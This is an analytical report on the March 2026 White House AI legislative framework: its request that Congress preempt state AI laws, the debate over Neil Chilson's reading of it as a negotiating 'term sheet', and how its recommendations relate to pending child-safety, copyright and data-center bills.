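# The March 2026 White House AI framework as a negotiating term sheet: the supporters' case and its critics

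## What the White House asked Congress to do in March 2026

The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence: Legislative Recommendations* (2026), published on 20 March, is a four-page list of requests to Congress. The Trump administration wanted a single national law on artificial intelligence (AI), covering subjects as varied as children's safety, copyright and the electricity that data centers use, that would override some state AI laws. The list has no legal force, and people disagreed from the first day about what it could accomplish.

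### Preemption, and why it takes an act of Congress

Preemption is the overriding of state law by federal law. It comes from the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land" and binds state judges to it even when their own state's law conflicts with it. Federal statutes commonly preempt some state laws on banking, air travel, medicines and car safety.

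*Federal Preemption* (2023), a Congressional Research Service report, divides federal preemption of state law into two kinds. Congress can preempt expressly, by including a clause in a statute that describes the state laws it displaces. Courts can also find preemption implied in a statute's structure and purpose. They do so where federal regulation covers a field so completely that it leaves the states no room (as with nuclear safety), where nobody could comply with both laws at once, or where a state law obstructs what Congress set out to do. In either case, judges look for Congress's purpose, starting with the words of the statute. The Supreme Court has sometimes, but inconsistently, presumed that Congress leaves the states' traditional powers over health, safety and welfare alone unless it clearly says otherwise. Congress can also add a savings clause, which protects named kinds of state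 law from preemption. The reach of a national AI law would therefore depend heavily on the wording of its preemption and savings clauses.

The general arguments about preemption are much older than AI. Supporters want uniform rules for companies that sell nationwide, and they trust the expertise of federal agencies. Opponents value states' freedom to try different policies, state governments' closeness to voters, and state courts' role in compensating people injured by products. State AI laws quickly became part of this dispute. In 2025, all 50 states introduced AI legislation and 38 adopted around 100 measures, according to the Congressional Progressive Caucus (2025), a group of left-leaning House Democrats, which cited these figures when it announced its opposition to preemption.

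A president cannot preempt state AI laws alone. An executive order announces policy and instructs federal officials, but it is not a statute. In *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Charlie Bullock (2025) concluded that Trump's December 2025 order did not and could not preempt any state AI law. The Brennan Center agreed in *Trump's AI Order Is More Bark than Bite* (2025) and noted that Congress had not delegated that power to the president.

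The executive branch has two narrower ways to override state law. It can issue a federal regulation that displaces state law, or the Justice Department can ask a court to strike down a state law as an unconstitutional burden on interstate commerce. Bullock expected little from either. Few federal AI regulations exist for a state law to conflict with. The Supreme Court held in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) that state laws generally survive interstate commerce challenges unless they deliberately favor local businesses over outsiders, which the disputed AI laws do not. Even repeated court victories would remove state laws one at a time, and only Congress can remove a whole category of them.

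### Two failures in Congress and an executive order

Congress had already had two chances to limit state regulation of AI. In 2025 the House passed a budget bill containing a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. The Senate's version would instead have denied states that regulated AI access to a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure, Insurance Journal (2025) reported. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, Senator Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, warned that the wording put a much larger sum at risk, $42 billion in broadband grants, and 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general joined the opposition.

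On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 for an amendment by Cantwell and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, that removed the provision. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote to keep it. Trump signed the budget bill on 4 July without the moratorium, as Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium For Now* records.

That count probably exaggerates how many senators had firm objections. The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025) attributes the defeat to a small Republican rebellion, which was enough because the party's majority was slim and the Democrats were united. Once the provision was lost, other Republicans had little to gain by voting for it. Not every opponent objected to a national law. Cantwell said afterward that the vote left senators free to work on a federal framework that would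 still protect consumers.

House Republicans made a second attempt at the end of the year, when they tried to put a similar rule into the annual defense policy bill, which Congress treats as must-pass. On 2 December Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, told reporters that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for it, though Republicans were still looking for others, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). Axios, in *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025), counted this as the White House's second major defeat on the issue that year, and said the failed proposal would have overridden most state AI laws without adding any federal rules in their place. In the March 2026 list, by contrast, the White House requested federal protections as well as preemption.

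Nine days after Scalise spoke, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Most of the order directs federal agencies to act against state AI laws while no national standard exists. It gave the Attorney General 30 days to form a task force that would sue states over their AI laws. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws and, as far as federal law allows, to cut those states off from broadband money meant for purposes other than building networks. It also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state rules, and the Federal Trade Commission to explain when federal law against deceptive practices overrides state laws that require AI models to alter truthful outputs.

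Bullock thought that, of these measures, the threat to funding was the most likely to influence states, particularly conservative ones with reason to avoid a fight with the administration. Estimates put the broadband money in question at more than $21 billion. But ABC News reported in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) that six months after the order, states were increasingly regulating AI anyway.

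The request to Congress originated in section 8 of the order, where Trump told two advisers to prepare a legislative recommendation for a uniform federal policy that would preempt conflicting state AI laws. He exempted child safety, data center infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms), and state governments' own purchase and use of AI. He set no deadline. Bullock pointed out that such a proposal has no effect until Congress enacts it, and judged inaction "by far the most likely outcome", since few bills become law even with presidential support.

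### Who wrote the framework, and what form it took

The two advisers were Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and David Sacks, then the president's special adviser for AI and crypto. Both had supported the moratorium that the Senate rejected, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). On 26 March, six days after the proposal's release, Reuters reported that Sacks was stepping down because his time as a special government employee had run out, and that he would co-chair the president's council of science and technology advisers.

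The framework has a cover and three pages of text, with seven numbered sections and 27 top-level recommendations, most of which begin "Congress should". It contains no bill text, definitions, sums of money or dates. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) classed it as a non-binding list that contains no orders for the executive branch. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, by contrast, dealt mainly with what federal agencies should do.

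Section I concerns children. The White House asks Congress to give parents control over privacy settings, screen time, content and accounts. AI services that minors are likely to use would have to check ages by "commercially reasonable" means, such as a parent's confirmation, and include features that reduce the risks of sexual exploitation and self-harm. The White House also warns Congress against open-ended liability that could lead to many more lawsuits.

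In Section II, on communities, the White House first asks Congress to ensure that households do not pay more for electricity because of new data centers. This would put into law the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, which seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, had signed that month, according to Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws* (2026). The White House also wants faster federal permits so that AI developers can generate or buy power on site, stronger enforcement against AI-enabled scams, and help for small businesses that adopt AI. It recommends that national security agencies acquire the technical skill to understand frontier models, the most capable AI systems, and plan for the dangers they might pose.

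In section III, on intellectual property, the administration says it believes that training AI models on copyrighted material is lawful, but it wants the courts to decide the question without interference from Congress. It suggests that Congress consider letting rights holders bargain collectively with AI companies without breaking antitrust law. It also suggests federal protection against unauthorized AI-generated imitations of a real person's voice or likeness, known as digital replicas, with exceptions for parody, satire and news reporting.

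Section IV has only two recommendations, both about free speech. Congress should stop the federal government from pressuring technology companies to change content for partisan or ideological reasons, and should give Americans a way to seek redress when an agency tries to censor what appears on an AI platform.

Section V, on innovation, calls for regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials where regulators relax some rules so that a company can test a product. It also calls for federal datasets in formats suitable for training AI. It says Congress should not create a new federal body to regulate AI and should rely on existing agencies and industry-led standards. Section VI, on workers, proposes adding AI training to existing education and apprenticeship programs, more federal study of how AI changes the tasks within jobs, and more support for land-grant universities.

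In section VII, the last, the White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens", while leaving states their generally applicable laws, their zoning powers and control over their own use of AI. It also said that states should not regulate AI development or penalize developers for a third party's unlawful conduct.

Much of this list consists of things Congress should not do, such as create a regulator, decide the copyright question or expose companies to open-ended liability. The first four sections cover the goals Trump had set for a national framework in the executive order, which were to protect children, prevent censorship, respect copyright and safeguard communities. The White House's press release, *President Donald J. Trump Unveils National AI Legislative Framework* (2026), leaves preemption off its numbered list of six objectives, then presents uniform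 national rules as necessary for all six.

Critics thought the framework was arranged to make its override of state law more appealing. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told Law360 that the document was hollow apart from one tough and binding provision, the override. Nothing in the text is actually binding, but less hostile readers also support Weissman's view of the priorities. CSET also took preemption to be part of the underlying goal, and suggested that the administration might have put child safety first to soften the override. Bullock had observed in December that advocates of preemption liked to say "federal framework" because the public prefers a national AI policy to a ban on state ones.

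### The timetable

The recommendations carry no deadline, but Kratsios gave Fox News a timeline on the eve of the release: "This year. As fast as we can." He added that the plan could win support from both parties. In the press release, the administration said it would work with Congress "in the coming months" on "legislation that the President can sign". Kratsios and Sacks had spent the previous weeks meeting lawmakers, including the Republican leadership of both chambers.

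Republican leaders needed Democratic votes to deliver the promised law in 2026, because most bills need sixty votes to end debate in the Senate and the party held fewer. On the day the White House released the framework, a group of House and Senate Democrats announced a bill to repeal the December executive order. CSET expected members of both parties to resist preemption, though it thought the approaching November midterm elections might increase the pressure on Congress to act. Some Democrats were willing to negotiate. By early June, Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts had joined the Republican Jay Obernolte of California on a draft that would preempt state laws for three years, as Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

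Supporters of the framework saw it as an opening offer, and Neil Chilson called it the President's "term sheet". A term sheet is a short, mostly non-binding outline of terms that parties exchange before anyone drafts a contract. Critics considered the framework a wish list, and the privacy group EPIC said in *White House AI Framework Protects AI Companies Not People* that it reflected what AI companies wanted.

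## The argument that the framework is a term sheet

Critics immediately complained that the framework contained very little. *Quick React* (Winters, 2026), a post for the Consumer Federation of America, called the framework's four pages "light on substance". Neil Chilson answered this kind of criticism on 8 April in *Four Pages That Could Reshape American AI Policy* (2026), an opinion article for Tech Policy Press. He argued that the critics had misjudged what kind of document the framework was.

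### Chilson's case

Chilson, a lawyer and computer scientist, heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute. The institute wants a political and cultural climate in which new technologies can "develop and thrive", according to *About Neil* (2025), a biography submitted for a House hearing. He was previously acting chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law. He also worked on removing barriers to innovation at Stand Together and the Charles Koch Institute, according to the International Center for Law & Economics' profile *Neil Chilson*.

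CalMatters' *Abundance Institute*, a page in its database of California legislation, lists the institute as opposed to state bills on automated decision systems and on independent verification organizations. In March 2025, Chilson and Smith (2025) advised the Trump administration on the AI strategy it published that July, in *Comment on Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*. Chilson also signed a coalition letter to Congress supporting the framework, two weeks before his article cited such a letter as evidence of broad backing.

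His central argument has three stated premises and one that he leaves unstated:

1. Critics dismiss the framework as empty, and it is only four pages long.
2. Early in a complex business deal, the parties often exchange term sheets that outline what they want.
3. The framework is President Trump's term sheet for his negotiations with Congress over AI law.
4. Nobody expects a term sheet to have the detail or the legal force of a finished contract (the unstated premise).

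Chilson concludes that the critics are wrong to fault the framework for being short. This is a good answer to a complaint about length alone, but it does not show that the four pages have any content, because a short term sheet can be as vague as a long one. He therefore adds a second claim, that the framework is "substantive because it is specific", and lists pending bills that he thinks it addresses. He spends much of the rest of the article denying that the White House offered nothing in return for preemption, that the exercise was partisan and that preemption would mean immunity for AI companies.

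Chilson had made a related point on the day of the release, when he told the Associated Press that the text covered "basically all the key sticking points" that might stop an AI bill, and that he saw in it an attempt to "build a larger tent". A useful term sheet has to raise the issues that could block a deal. But *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (Kim and O'Brien, 2026), the article that quoted him, also reported two omissions. The White House had left out the protection that AI safety advocates wanted against catastrophic risks such as out-of-control AI agents. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, said the plan lacked strong accountability for AI companies. If either issue could lose the bill Democratic votes in the Senate, the framework did not cover all the key sticking points.

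The end of Chilson's article does not fit well with its comparison of the framework to a term sheet. He writes that the four pages could shape national AI law for decades if members of Congress are willing to follow Trump. The recipient of a term sheet usually crosses out some terms, adds others and sends it back. But Chilson describes success as Congress doing what the President asked, which leaves little for the two sides to negotiate.

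### How a business term sheet works

Term sheets are common in venture capital, where investors buy shares in young companies. An investor might offer $10 million for new shares in a company that both sides value at $40 million before the investment. The company is then worth $50 million, and the investor owns a fifth of it. The term sheet lists those figures, how many board seats the investor gets, which decisions the investor can block, and who gets paid first if somebody buys the company. Lawyers then turn these few pages into a purchase agreement, a new corporate charter and several other contracts, while the investor examines the company's accounts. Either side can withdraw until they sign the final contracts.

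Most of the terms in a term sheet are not binding, but a few clauses usually are. A confidentiality clause bars the parties from disclosing the offer. An exclusivity or "no-shop" clause bars the company from seeking a better offer for a fixed period, often a month or two. Many term sheets also settle who pays the lawyers. The model term sheet of the National Venture Capital Association, a US trade body, makes these clauses binding but does not commit anyone to the investment itself.

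Business people tend to keep to the non-binding terms as well. Cathy Hwang interviewed merger lawyers for *Deal Momentum* (2018), a law review article, to find out why sophisticated companies use agreements that no court would enforce. She found that by the time the parties sign, they have usually settled the hardest questions and done enough work that they want to finish. A party that reopens the price at that point also damages its reputation with people it may need again.

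A very short term sheet is occasionally worth a great deal. In 2006 two American drug companies, SIGA Technologies and PharmAthene, drew up a two-page outline of a license for a smallpox drug and marked it "Non Binding Terms." They then signed contracts that required them to negotiate a license in good faith on those terms if their planned merger failed. The merger failed, and SIGA, whose drug by then looked more valuable, demanded much more money. The Delaware Supreme Court ruled in 2013 that SIGA had broken its duty to negotiate in good faith, and in 2015 it upheld damages of $113 million before interest.

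The case supports Chilson's point about length, since two pages were enough. But those pages specified payments and royalties, and a separate binding contract required both companies to negotiate from them. The White House framework contains no figures, and no agreement requires Congress to negotiate from it.

### Who is bargaining, and over what

The founder of a company can sign a term sheet on the company's behalf. Congress has 535 voting members, and none of them can sign for the others. A bill has to get through committees and pass both chambers in identical form, and different members can change its terms at each stage. The President has no vote at these stages. He can only sign or veto the bill Congress passes, and two-thirds of each chamber can override his veto.

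The states would give up the most under the deal, and they have no seat in the negotiation. The law firm ZwillGen called the preemption request "a large transfer of policy authority upward". Its *White House AI Policy Framework* (2026) says broad preemption may be the least achievable part of the package, because members of Congress often stay loyal to their states' interests even when legislating for the whole country. The firm thought narrower preemption, limited to particular issues, could pass.

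Congress had already refused the main term, as Jones (2026) noted in *Statement*, a response for the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group concerned with the dangers of AI. The White House's answer does resemble a negotiation, since a party whose first demand has failed often comes back with a smaller one and some concessions. In *Trump Administration AI Policy Framework Calls on Congress to Enact Legislation* (2026), the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine wrote that the scope of preemption "seems modest" beside the administration's earlier positions. The new demand is larger in one respect, however, because the 2025 moratorium would have expired after ten years and the March text has no end date.

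The White House makes its demand for preemption fairly clear. Its only recommendation that uses the word "must" concerns what preemption has to achieve, while it asks Congress only to "consider" collective licensing for copyright holders and protection against digital replicas. Its offer in return is harder to identify. Chilson writes that anyone who sees no offer has ignored six of the seven sections, which cover children, fraud, electricity bills and other concerns that both parties share.

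Congress would have to enact the measures in those six sections, so Trump cannot grant them himself, and members could pass a child safety law without preempting anything. He can offer his signature and his influence over Republicans, and the six sections make most sense as a list of measures he would support if preemption came with them. But the White House did not make that exchange explicit or say which measures Trump would drop if Congress refused preemption.

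Readers also disagreed about how substantial the offer was. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The White House AI Framework Represents Real Progress*, a sympathetic review, called the proposals for workers perhaps the weakest section. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, counted the powers left to the states as concessions but warned that the most important one might be narrower than it looks, because the legal meaning of "general applicability" is uncertain.

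The essay *The Federal AI Policy Framework*, on the forum LessWrong, explicitly assessed the document as an offer. Its author welcomed the free speech section and the rules on checking children's ages, but concluded that in return for what the states would lose, "the offer is essentially nothing". The states would lose SB 53 and the RAISE Act, the California and New York laws on frontier model safety, and Congress would not replace them with federal rules on AI development. The author might still accept a well-written bill that exempted state laws on frontier risks. This response is some evidence for Chilson's reading, because the four-page document was clear enough for an opponent to assess its terms and propose different ones, as the recipient of a term sheet would.

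On 10 June, Stan (2026) reported in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety laws* that the administration was negotiating an explicit trade that would block state AI laws in return for the Kids Online Safety Act, the NO FAKES Act on digital replicas, and federal age verification. Free speech groups objected, so winning some supporters meant losing others. This offer was much closer to a term sheet than the March text, in which the only statute the White House named was the Take It Down Act, which was already in force.

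### The walk-away point and the veto

The framework contains no walk-away point, meaning the worst deal a negotiator would accept over no deal. The White House set no minimum scope for preemption and threatened no veto. It came closest to a fixed condition in its press release, where it stated that the framework "can succeed only if it is applied uniformly across the United States". Citizens Against Government Waste, in *White House Releases Framework for AI*, read this as making a national framework essential, though the statement leaves open how many state laws a bill would have to override.

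Without a deal, the states keep their AI laws and go on passing new ones, subject to the lawsuits and funding threats in the December 2025 executive order. The larger difficulty for the White House is that many of Trump's opponents are content with that situation, while he wants to end it.

Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal developed a simple model of this problem in 1978 to study how an agenda-setter bargains with voters, and Charles Cameron built on it in *Veto Bargaining* (2000) to study presidents and Congress. The model places policies on a line and assumes that each side prefers the policy closest to its ideal. Suppose that 0 stands for current law, with no federal override of state AI laws, and 10 for overriding them all. Suppose also that Trump's ideal is 8 and that the members whose votes decide the outcome prefer 2. If Congress passes a bill at 2, a veto would leave the law at 0,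 even further from Trump's ideal. He should therefore sign the bill, and a threat to veto anything below 6 would not be believable.

The veto is much stronger when a president wants less change than Congress does. Suppose the line now measures new federal rules for AI developers, again with current law at 0. If Trump's ideal is 1, he prefers current law to any bill above 2. A Congress that wants 8 and cannot override a veto has to settle for 2. In *Presidential Influence on Congressional Appropriations Decisions* (1988), Roderick Kiewiet and Mathew McCubbins found the same asymmetry in federal spending. Presidents who wanted to spend less than Congress could use the veto to hold spending down, but the veto did not help presidents who wanted to spend more.

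The veto alone therefore helps Trump stop federal regulation more than it helps him obtain preemption. Londono's (2026) argument relied on this blocking power in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach to AI Policy*, a November post for the libertarian Cato Institute. He expected members of the new Congress to want heavy regulation, but thought the prospect of a veto would push them toward something lighter.

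Trump could try to use this blocking power to win preemption by refusing to sign federal AI rules that members badly want unless the same bill overrides state laws. The exchange Stan reported in June takes this form. This tactic is the best bargaining rationale for the term-sheet idea, but it works only if members believe Trump would veto a popular child safety bill, and the White House made no such threat in March.

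### What makes the President keep to his terms

A company that signs a term sheet risks its reputation, and sometimes a lawsuit, if it changes its demands. Trump took on no comparable obligation. He could support different terms the following week, and members of Congress could pursue rival proposals because they were not bound by anything like a no-shop clause. The bipartisan draft that Roll Call described in June limited preemption to three years.

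The administration's position shifted within months. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reported that a new frontier model had led officials to reconsider AI safety, an idea they had scorned a year earlier. On 12 June the government used export controls to restrict two new models from the AI company Anthropic, which disabled them for all customers to comply.

Two months after he presented the framework as the President's terms, Chilson objected strongly to the President's action. In *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?*, a post for the newsletter Out of Control, he and Adam Thierer wrote that the action "signals a change" from the administration's earlier emphasis on speeding up AI. They asked Congress for a law on frontier model safety with clear standards and transparent procedures. The March recommendations had included no such law, only more expertise and planning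 in the national security agencies.

After the November midterm elections, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) noted in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that bills Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse, and that Democrats will then control both chambers. If the White House wants to keep negotiating on its March terms, it will have to do so with Democratic committee chairs.

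### How a request can matter without binding anyone

These differences weaken the comparison with business, but a president's request can influence Congress in other ways. The best documented is setting the agenda, the short list of subjects that Congress takes seriously at any one time. John Kingdon interviewed officials, congressional staff and lobbyists in the late 1970s for *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He concluded that no other single person can do as much as the president to put a subject on the agenda, but that the president cannot control which solutions Congress considers or what it finally decides. George Edwards and Andrew Barrett's *Presidential Agenda Setting in Congress* (2000) similarly found that presidents' major proposals almost always got attention in Congress but became law much less often.

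Several early assessments credited the framework with this kind of influence. CSET noted that earlier White House AI documents had set out strategy, whereas this one explicitly called for legislation. In *Takeaways from the White House's Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026) judged it the clearest statement so far of what the administration wanted from Congress, though short on details. ZwillGen expected committees and trade groups to draw talking points from it and use it to organize draft bills.

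The response of the industry group TechNet illustrates Kingdon's distinction between the agenda and the solutions. Its AI policy lead, Liz O'Bagy, wrote in *Trump AI framework puts ball in Congress's court* (Washington Examiner, 2026) that the White House had put AI legislation "squarely on the congressional agenda". She then proposed solutions of her own, including testing methods from the National Institute of Standards and Technology and baseline transparency standards for AI models, neither of which the White House had recommended.

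A president's request can also show Congress which bills he would veto. Cameron found that when the president and Congress came from different parties, veto threats against important bills usually brought concessions. But members have to guess whether a president is exaggerating. In Steven Matthews's mathematical model of this problem, *Veto Threats* (1989), a president can credibly tell Congress whether he would accept its favorite bill or needs a concession, but not his exact position, because he gains by overstating his demands. By this account, members would have learned more from a plain threat to veto any bill setting federal AI rules without preemption than from 27 recommendations with no threat attached.

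Finally, the president's request is a cue to his party. Republican members who had no firm view on AI law could learn from the framework what their president supported, and House Republican leaders endorsed it the same day. The cue can also repel the other party. Frances Lee's *Dividers, Not Uniters* (2008), a study of Senate votes from 1981 to 2004, found that senators split more sharply along party lines once a subject was on the president's agenda, even when it had little to do with the usual left-right disagreements. That is a serious drawback for a bill that needs Democratic votes in the Senate.

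### The outlines of 1997 and 2012

Two earlier presidents published policy outlines for new digital technology, with very different results. Bill Clinton's *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce* came out on 1 July 1997, when Republicans controlled both chambers of Congress. It set out five principles, the first being that the private sector should lead, and asked for a "predictable, minimalist, consistent and simple legal environment" for online trade. It also made recommendations in nine areas, including taxes, copyright and privacy. On the same day, Clinton directed federal agencies to carry out parts of it, so some work could begin without Congress.

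A series of fairly narrow laws followed:

| Request or position in 1997 | What followed |
|---|---|
| No new taxes on internet commerce | The Internet Tax Freedom Act (1998) barred states from new taxes on internet access for three years; Congress made the ban permanent in 2016 |
| Approval of two international copyright treaties and laws to implement them | The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (1998) |
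| Legal recognition of electronic contracts, mainly through uniform state laws | The E-SIGN Act (2000) gave electronic signatures legal force nationwide |
| Self-regulation by industry on privacy | Congress departed from this for children under 13, in the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (1998) |

Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden introduced the internet tax bill in March 1997, before Clinton's outline appeared, so the outline does not fully explain the laws that followed. Still, the record supports Chilson's view that a non-binding White House statement can precede a substantial body of law, including laws that override the states.

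Barack Obama's Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights appeared in February 2012, in the White House report *Consumer Data Privacy in a Networked World*. Its seven rights included individual control over personal data, transparency and security. Obama asked Congress to put them into law, let the FTC and state attorneys general enforce them, and preempt inconsistent state laws. Companies that followed approved codes of conduct would get some protection from enforcement. In the meantime, the Commerce Department brought companies and consumer groups together to write voluntary codes, and they produced one for mobile apps in 2013.

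The administration did not publish a draft bill until February 2015, three years after the outline, by which time Republicans controlled both chambers. Privacy groups considered the draft too weak, and technology companies considered it too burdensome. Congress never passed it. California enacted a general privacy law in 2018 and other states followed, which made the national uniformity Obama had sought harder to achieve.

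Both outlines were far longer than four pages, so length does not explain why one did better. The difference in scope between the requests probably mattered, although two cases cannot settle the cause. Most of the laws Congress enacted after 1997 dealt with one problem at a time, and the preemption in those laws covered narrow subjects such as taxes and signatures. Obama wanted a single law for the whole economy that combined new enforcement powers with preemption.

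Trump's framework favors light regulation, as Clinton's did, and calls for a broad law, as Obama's did. The history suggests that its parts, such as protection against digital replicas, would have a better chance of passing as individual bills. But if Congress passed the popular parts by themselves, the White House would have much less to trade for preemption.

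## Whether the recommendations take sides on live bills

Chilson calls the framework specific because each section "maps onto a live policy fight in Congress". He writes that when the President takes a position on child safety, the President is "effectively weighing in" on the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), COPPA 2.0 and the KIDS Act. On intellectual property, Chilson names the NO FAKES Act and the TRAIN Act.

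A document can address a bill's subject without taking a position on the bill. A fair test of Chilson's claim is whether a member of Congress who wanted to follow the White House could learn from the framework how to vote on a bill or what to change in it. The table applies this test to his five bills and to Senator Tom Cotton's DATA Act, which concerns electricity for data centers. *Trump Just Released a Framework To Govern AI*, an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, connected that act to the framework. The White House did not name any of the six bills.

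| Bill | What it would do | Words in the framework | Position on the bill | Progress in Congress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KOSA | Make online platforms take reasonable care to prevent certain harms to minors | "robust tools" for parents, but no "open-ended liability" | Narrows it | The Senate Commerce Committee approved it on 5 August 2026 |
| COPPA 2.0 | Extend children's online privacy law to teenagers and ban advertising targeted at minors | "existing child privacy protections apply to AI systems" | Leaves it open | The Senate passed it on 5 March 2026 |
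| KIDS Act | Make platforms adopt "reasonable policies" against certain harms and offer parental controls, including for chatbots | "robust tools"; "features that reduce the risks" | Mostly supports it | The House passed it on 29 June 2026 |
| NO FAKES Act | Give people a federal right over digital replicas of their voice and likeness | "consider establishing a federal framework", but do not let it "stifle free speech online" | Supports the aim, narrows the means | The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it on 18 June 2026 |
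| TRAIN Act | Let copyright holders subpoena AI developers' training records | no "actions that would impact the judiciary's resolution" of fair use | Leaves it open, leaning against | It went to the Senate Judiciary Committee in July 2025 |
| DATA Act | Exempt new off-grid power systems from federal electricity regulation | "streamline federal permitting" for "on-site and behind-the-meter power generation" | Supports the aim, leaves the method open | It went to committees in the Senate in January 2026 and the House in April |

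### Privacy, parental controls and age checks

The Senate passed COPPA 2.0 without objection two weeks before the White House published its recommendations. The bill updates the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998, which restricts what websites can collect from children under 13. According to The Washington Times (2026), it would extend those restrictions to teenagers from 13 to 16 unless they consent to the collection. According to the Office of Senator Bill Cassidy's *Cassidy Legislation to Protect Children and Teens Online Passes Senate* (2026), it would also ban targeted advertising to minors and require an "Eraser Button" for deleting their data.

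The White House asked Congress only to affirm that "existing child privacy protections" apply to AI systems. In March 2026, federal law protected children under 13. A member of Congress could therefore vote for or against protecting teenagers and still follow the recommendation. The White House would have given up very little by endorsing a bill that no senator had opposed, so its silence is hard to read as a negotiating position.

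The KIDS Act is a much closer match. The House Energy and Commerce Committee assembled it from 12 bills and approved it in March on a party-line vote, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026). Platforms would need "reasonable policies" against harms such as threats of violence, sexual exploitation and drug sales, and would have to offer parental controls for online games, private messages and AI chatbots. The White House had asked for similar controls and for features that reduce the risk of sexual exploitation, so a member following its advice had good reason to vote for the bill.

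The version that the House passed, by 267 votes to 117, suited the White House less well. To win Democratic support, the committee's Republican chair, Brett Guthrie, agreed to let states pass stricter laws. Frank Pallone, its senior Democrat, called the bill "a floor, not the ceiling" and said states could even impose a duty of care on platforms. The White House had asked Congress not to override states' generally applicable laws on child protection, a narrower category that may leave out a state law written specifically for chatbots.

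The White House was more specific about age checks than the child safety bills Chilson names. It wanted Congress to require these checks and would accept a parent's confirmation. The KIDS Act does not explicitly require platforms to verify ages, although Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that fear of liability would push them to do it. The 2025 Senate version of KOSA stated that it did not require age verification.

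The recommendation bears more directly on the GUARD Act, a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would make chatbot companies verify their users' ages and keep minors away from AI companions. The recommended age check, which a parent's word can satisfy, is much weaker than what those senators wanted. So the White House did take a side on this bill, which Chilson does not mention.

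### KOSA and "open-ended liability"

It is harder to tell whether the recommendations take a side on KOSA. Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn's bill would give platforms a duty of care to prevent harms to minors, including eating disorders, depression and anxiety. A duty of care is a legal obligation to act as a reasonably careful person or company would in the circumstances. The law does not list the required steps in advance, so a regulator or court decides afterward whether the company did enough, given what it knew.

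The White House wanted required safety features without "open-ended liability". Whether Congress can provide both depends on how it writes the requirement. Suppose a 15-year-old discusses self-harm with a chatbot for several weeks, and the company's own data show that teenagers ignore the crisis hotline number on the screen. Congress could regulate the company in several ways:

- **Required features.** The law tells the company to display the hotline number and send alerts to parents. A company that does both has complied, even if it knows that teenagers ignore the number.
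- **Reasonable policies.** The law follows the KIDS Act's approach and tells the company to adopt sensible policies against self-harm. An investigator would examine the policies and whether the company carried them out.
- **A duty of care.** The law tells the company to take reasonable care in designing the chatbot. An investigator could ask why the company did not change the product once it had seen its own data.

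The White House's phrase "implement features" best fits the first approach. Its warning about liability applies most strongly to a duty of care, because a company cannot be sure in advance how much care is enough. On this reading, a member of Congress following the White House would keep KOSA's parental tools and remove its duty of care. House Republicans did roughly that in the KIDS Act, which includes a version of KOSA without the duty. Mary Graw Leary, a law professor at Catholic University, objected that the result would shield social media companies from having to design safe products.

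KOSA's supporters have a good answer to the charge of open-ended liability. The 2025 text limited the duty to a fixed list of harms and to design features that foreseeably contribute to them. Only the Federal Trade Commission could enforce the duty, and families gained no new right to sue under it. Lawyers might still cite a breach as evidence in state courts, but a duty with these limits would not by itself allow unlimited private claims. The bill also mainly covered social networks, games, messaging apps and streaming services, whereas the White House recommendations were about AI services.

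The recommendation therefore supports a vote either for or against KOSA, depending on what a member thinks "open-ended" means. In *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, a Holland & Knight law firm alert, Crossan, Franco and Serafino (2026) described the White House's approach to child safety as moderating. They contrasted it with Blackburn's separate draft AI law, which would impose a duty of care on chatbot developers. Their description indicates the general direction of the advice, but not how much of KOSA's duty of care the White House would accept.

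The administration's later conduct suggests that its objection was negotiable. The June trade that Stan described offered KOSA in return for three years of preemption. Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) reports that Blackburn's office specified "the Senate version of KOSA" for the package. That version included the duty of care. By then KOSA had 73 Senate co-sponsors, which made it valuable to anyone seeking votes.

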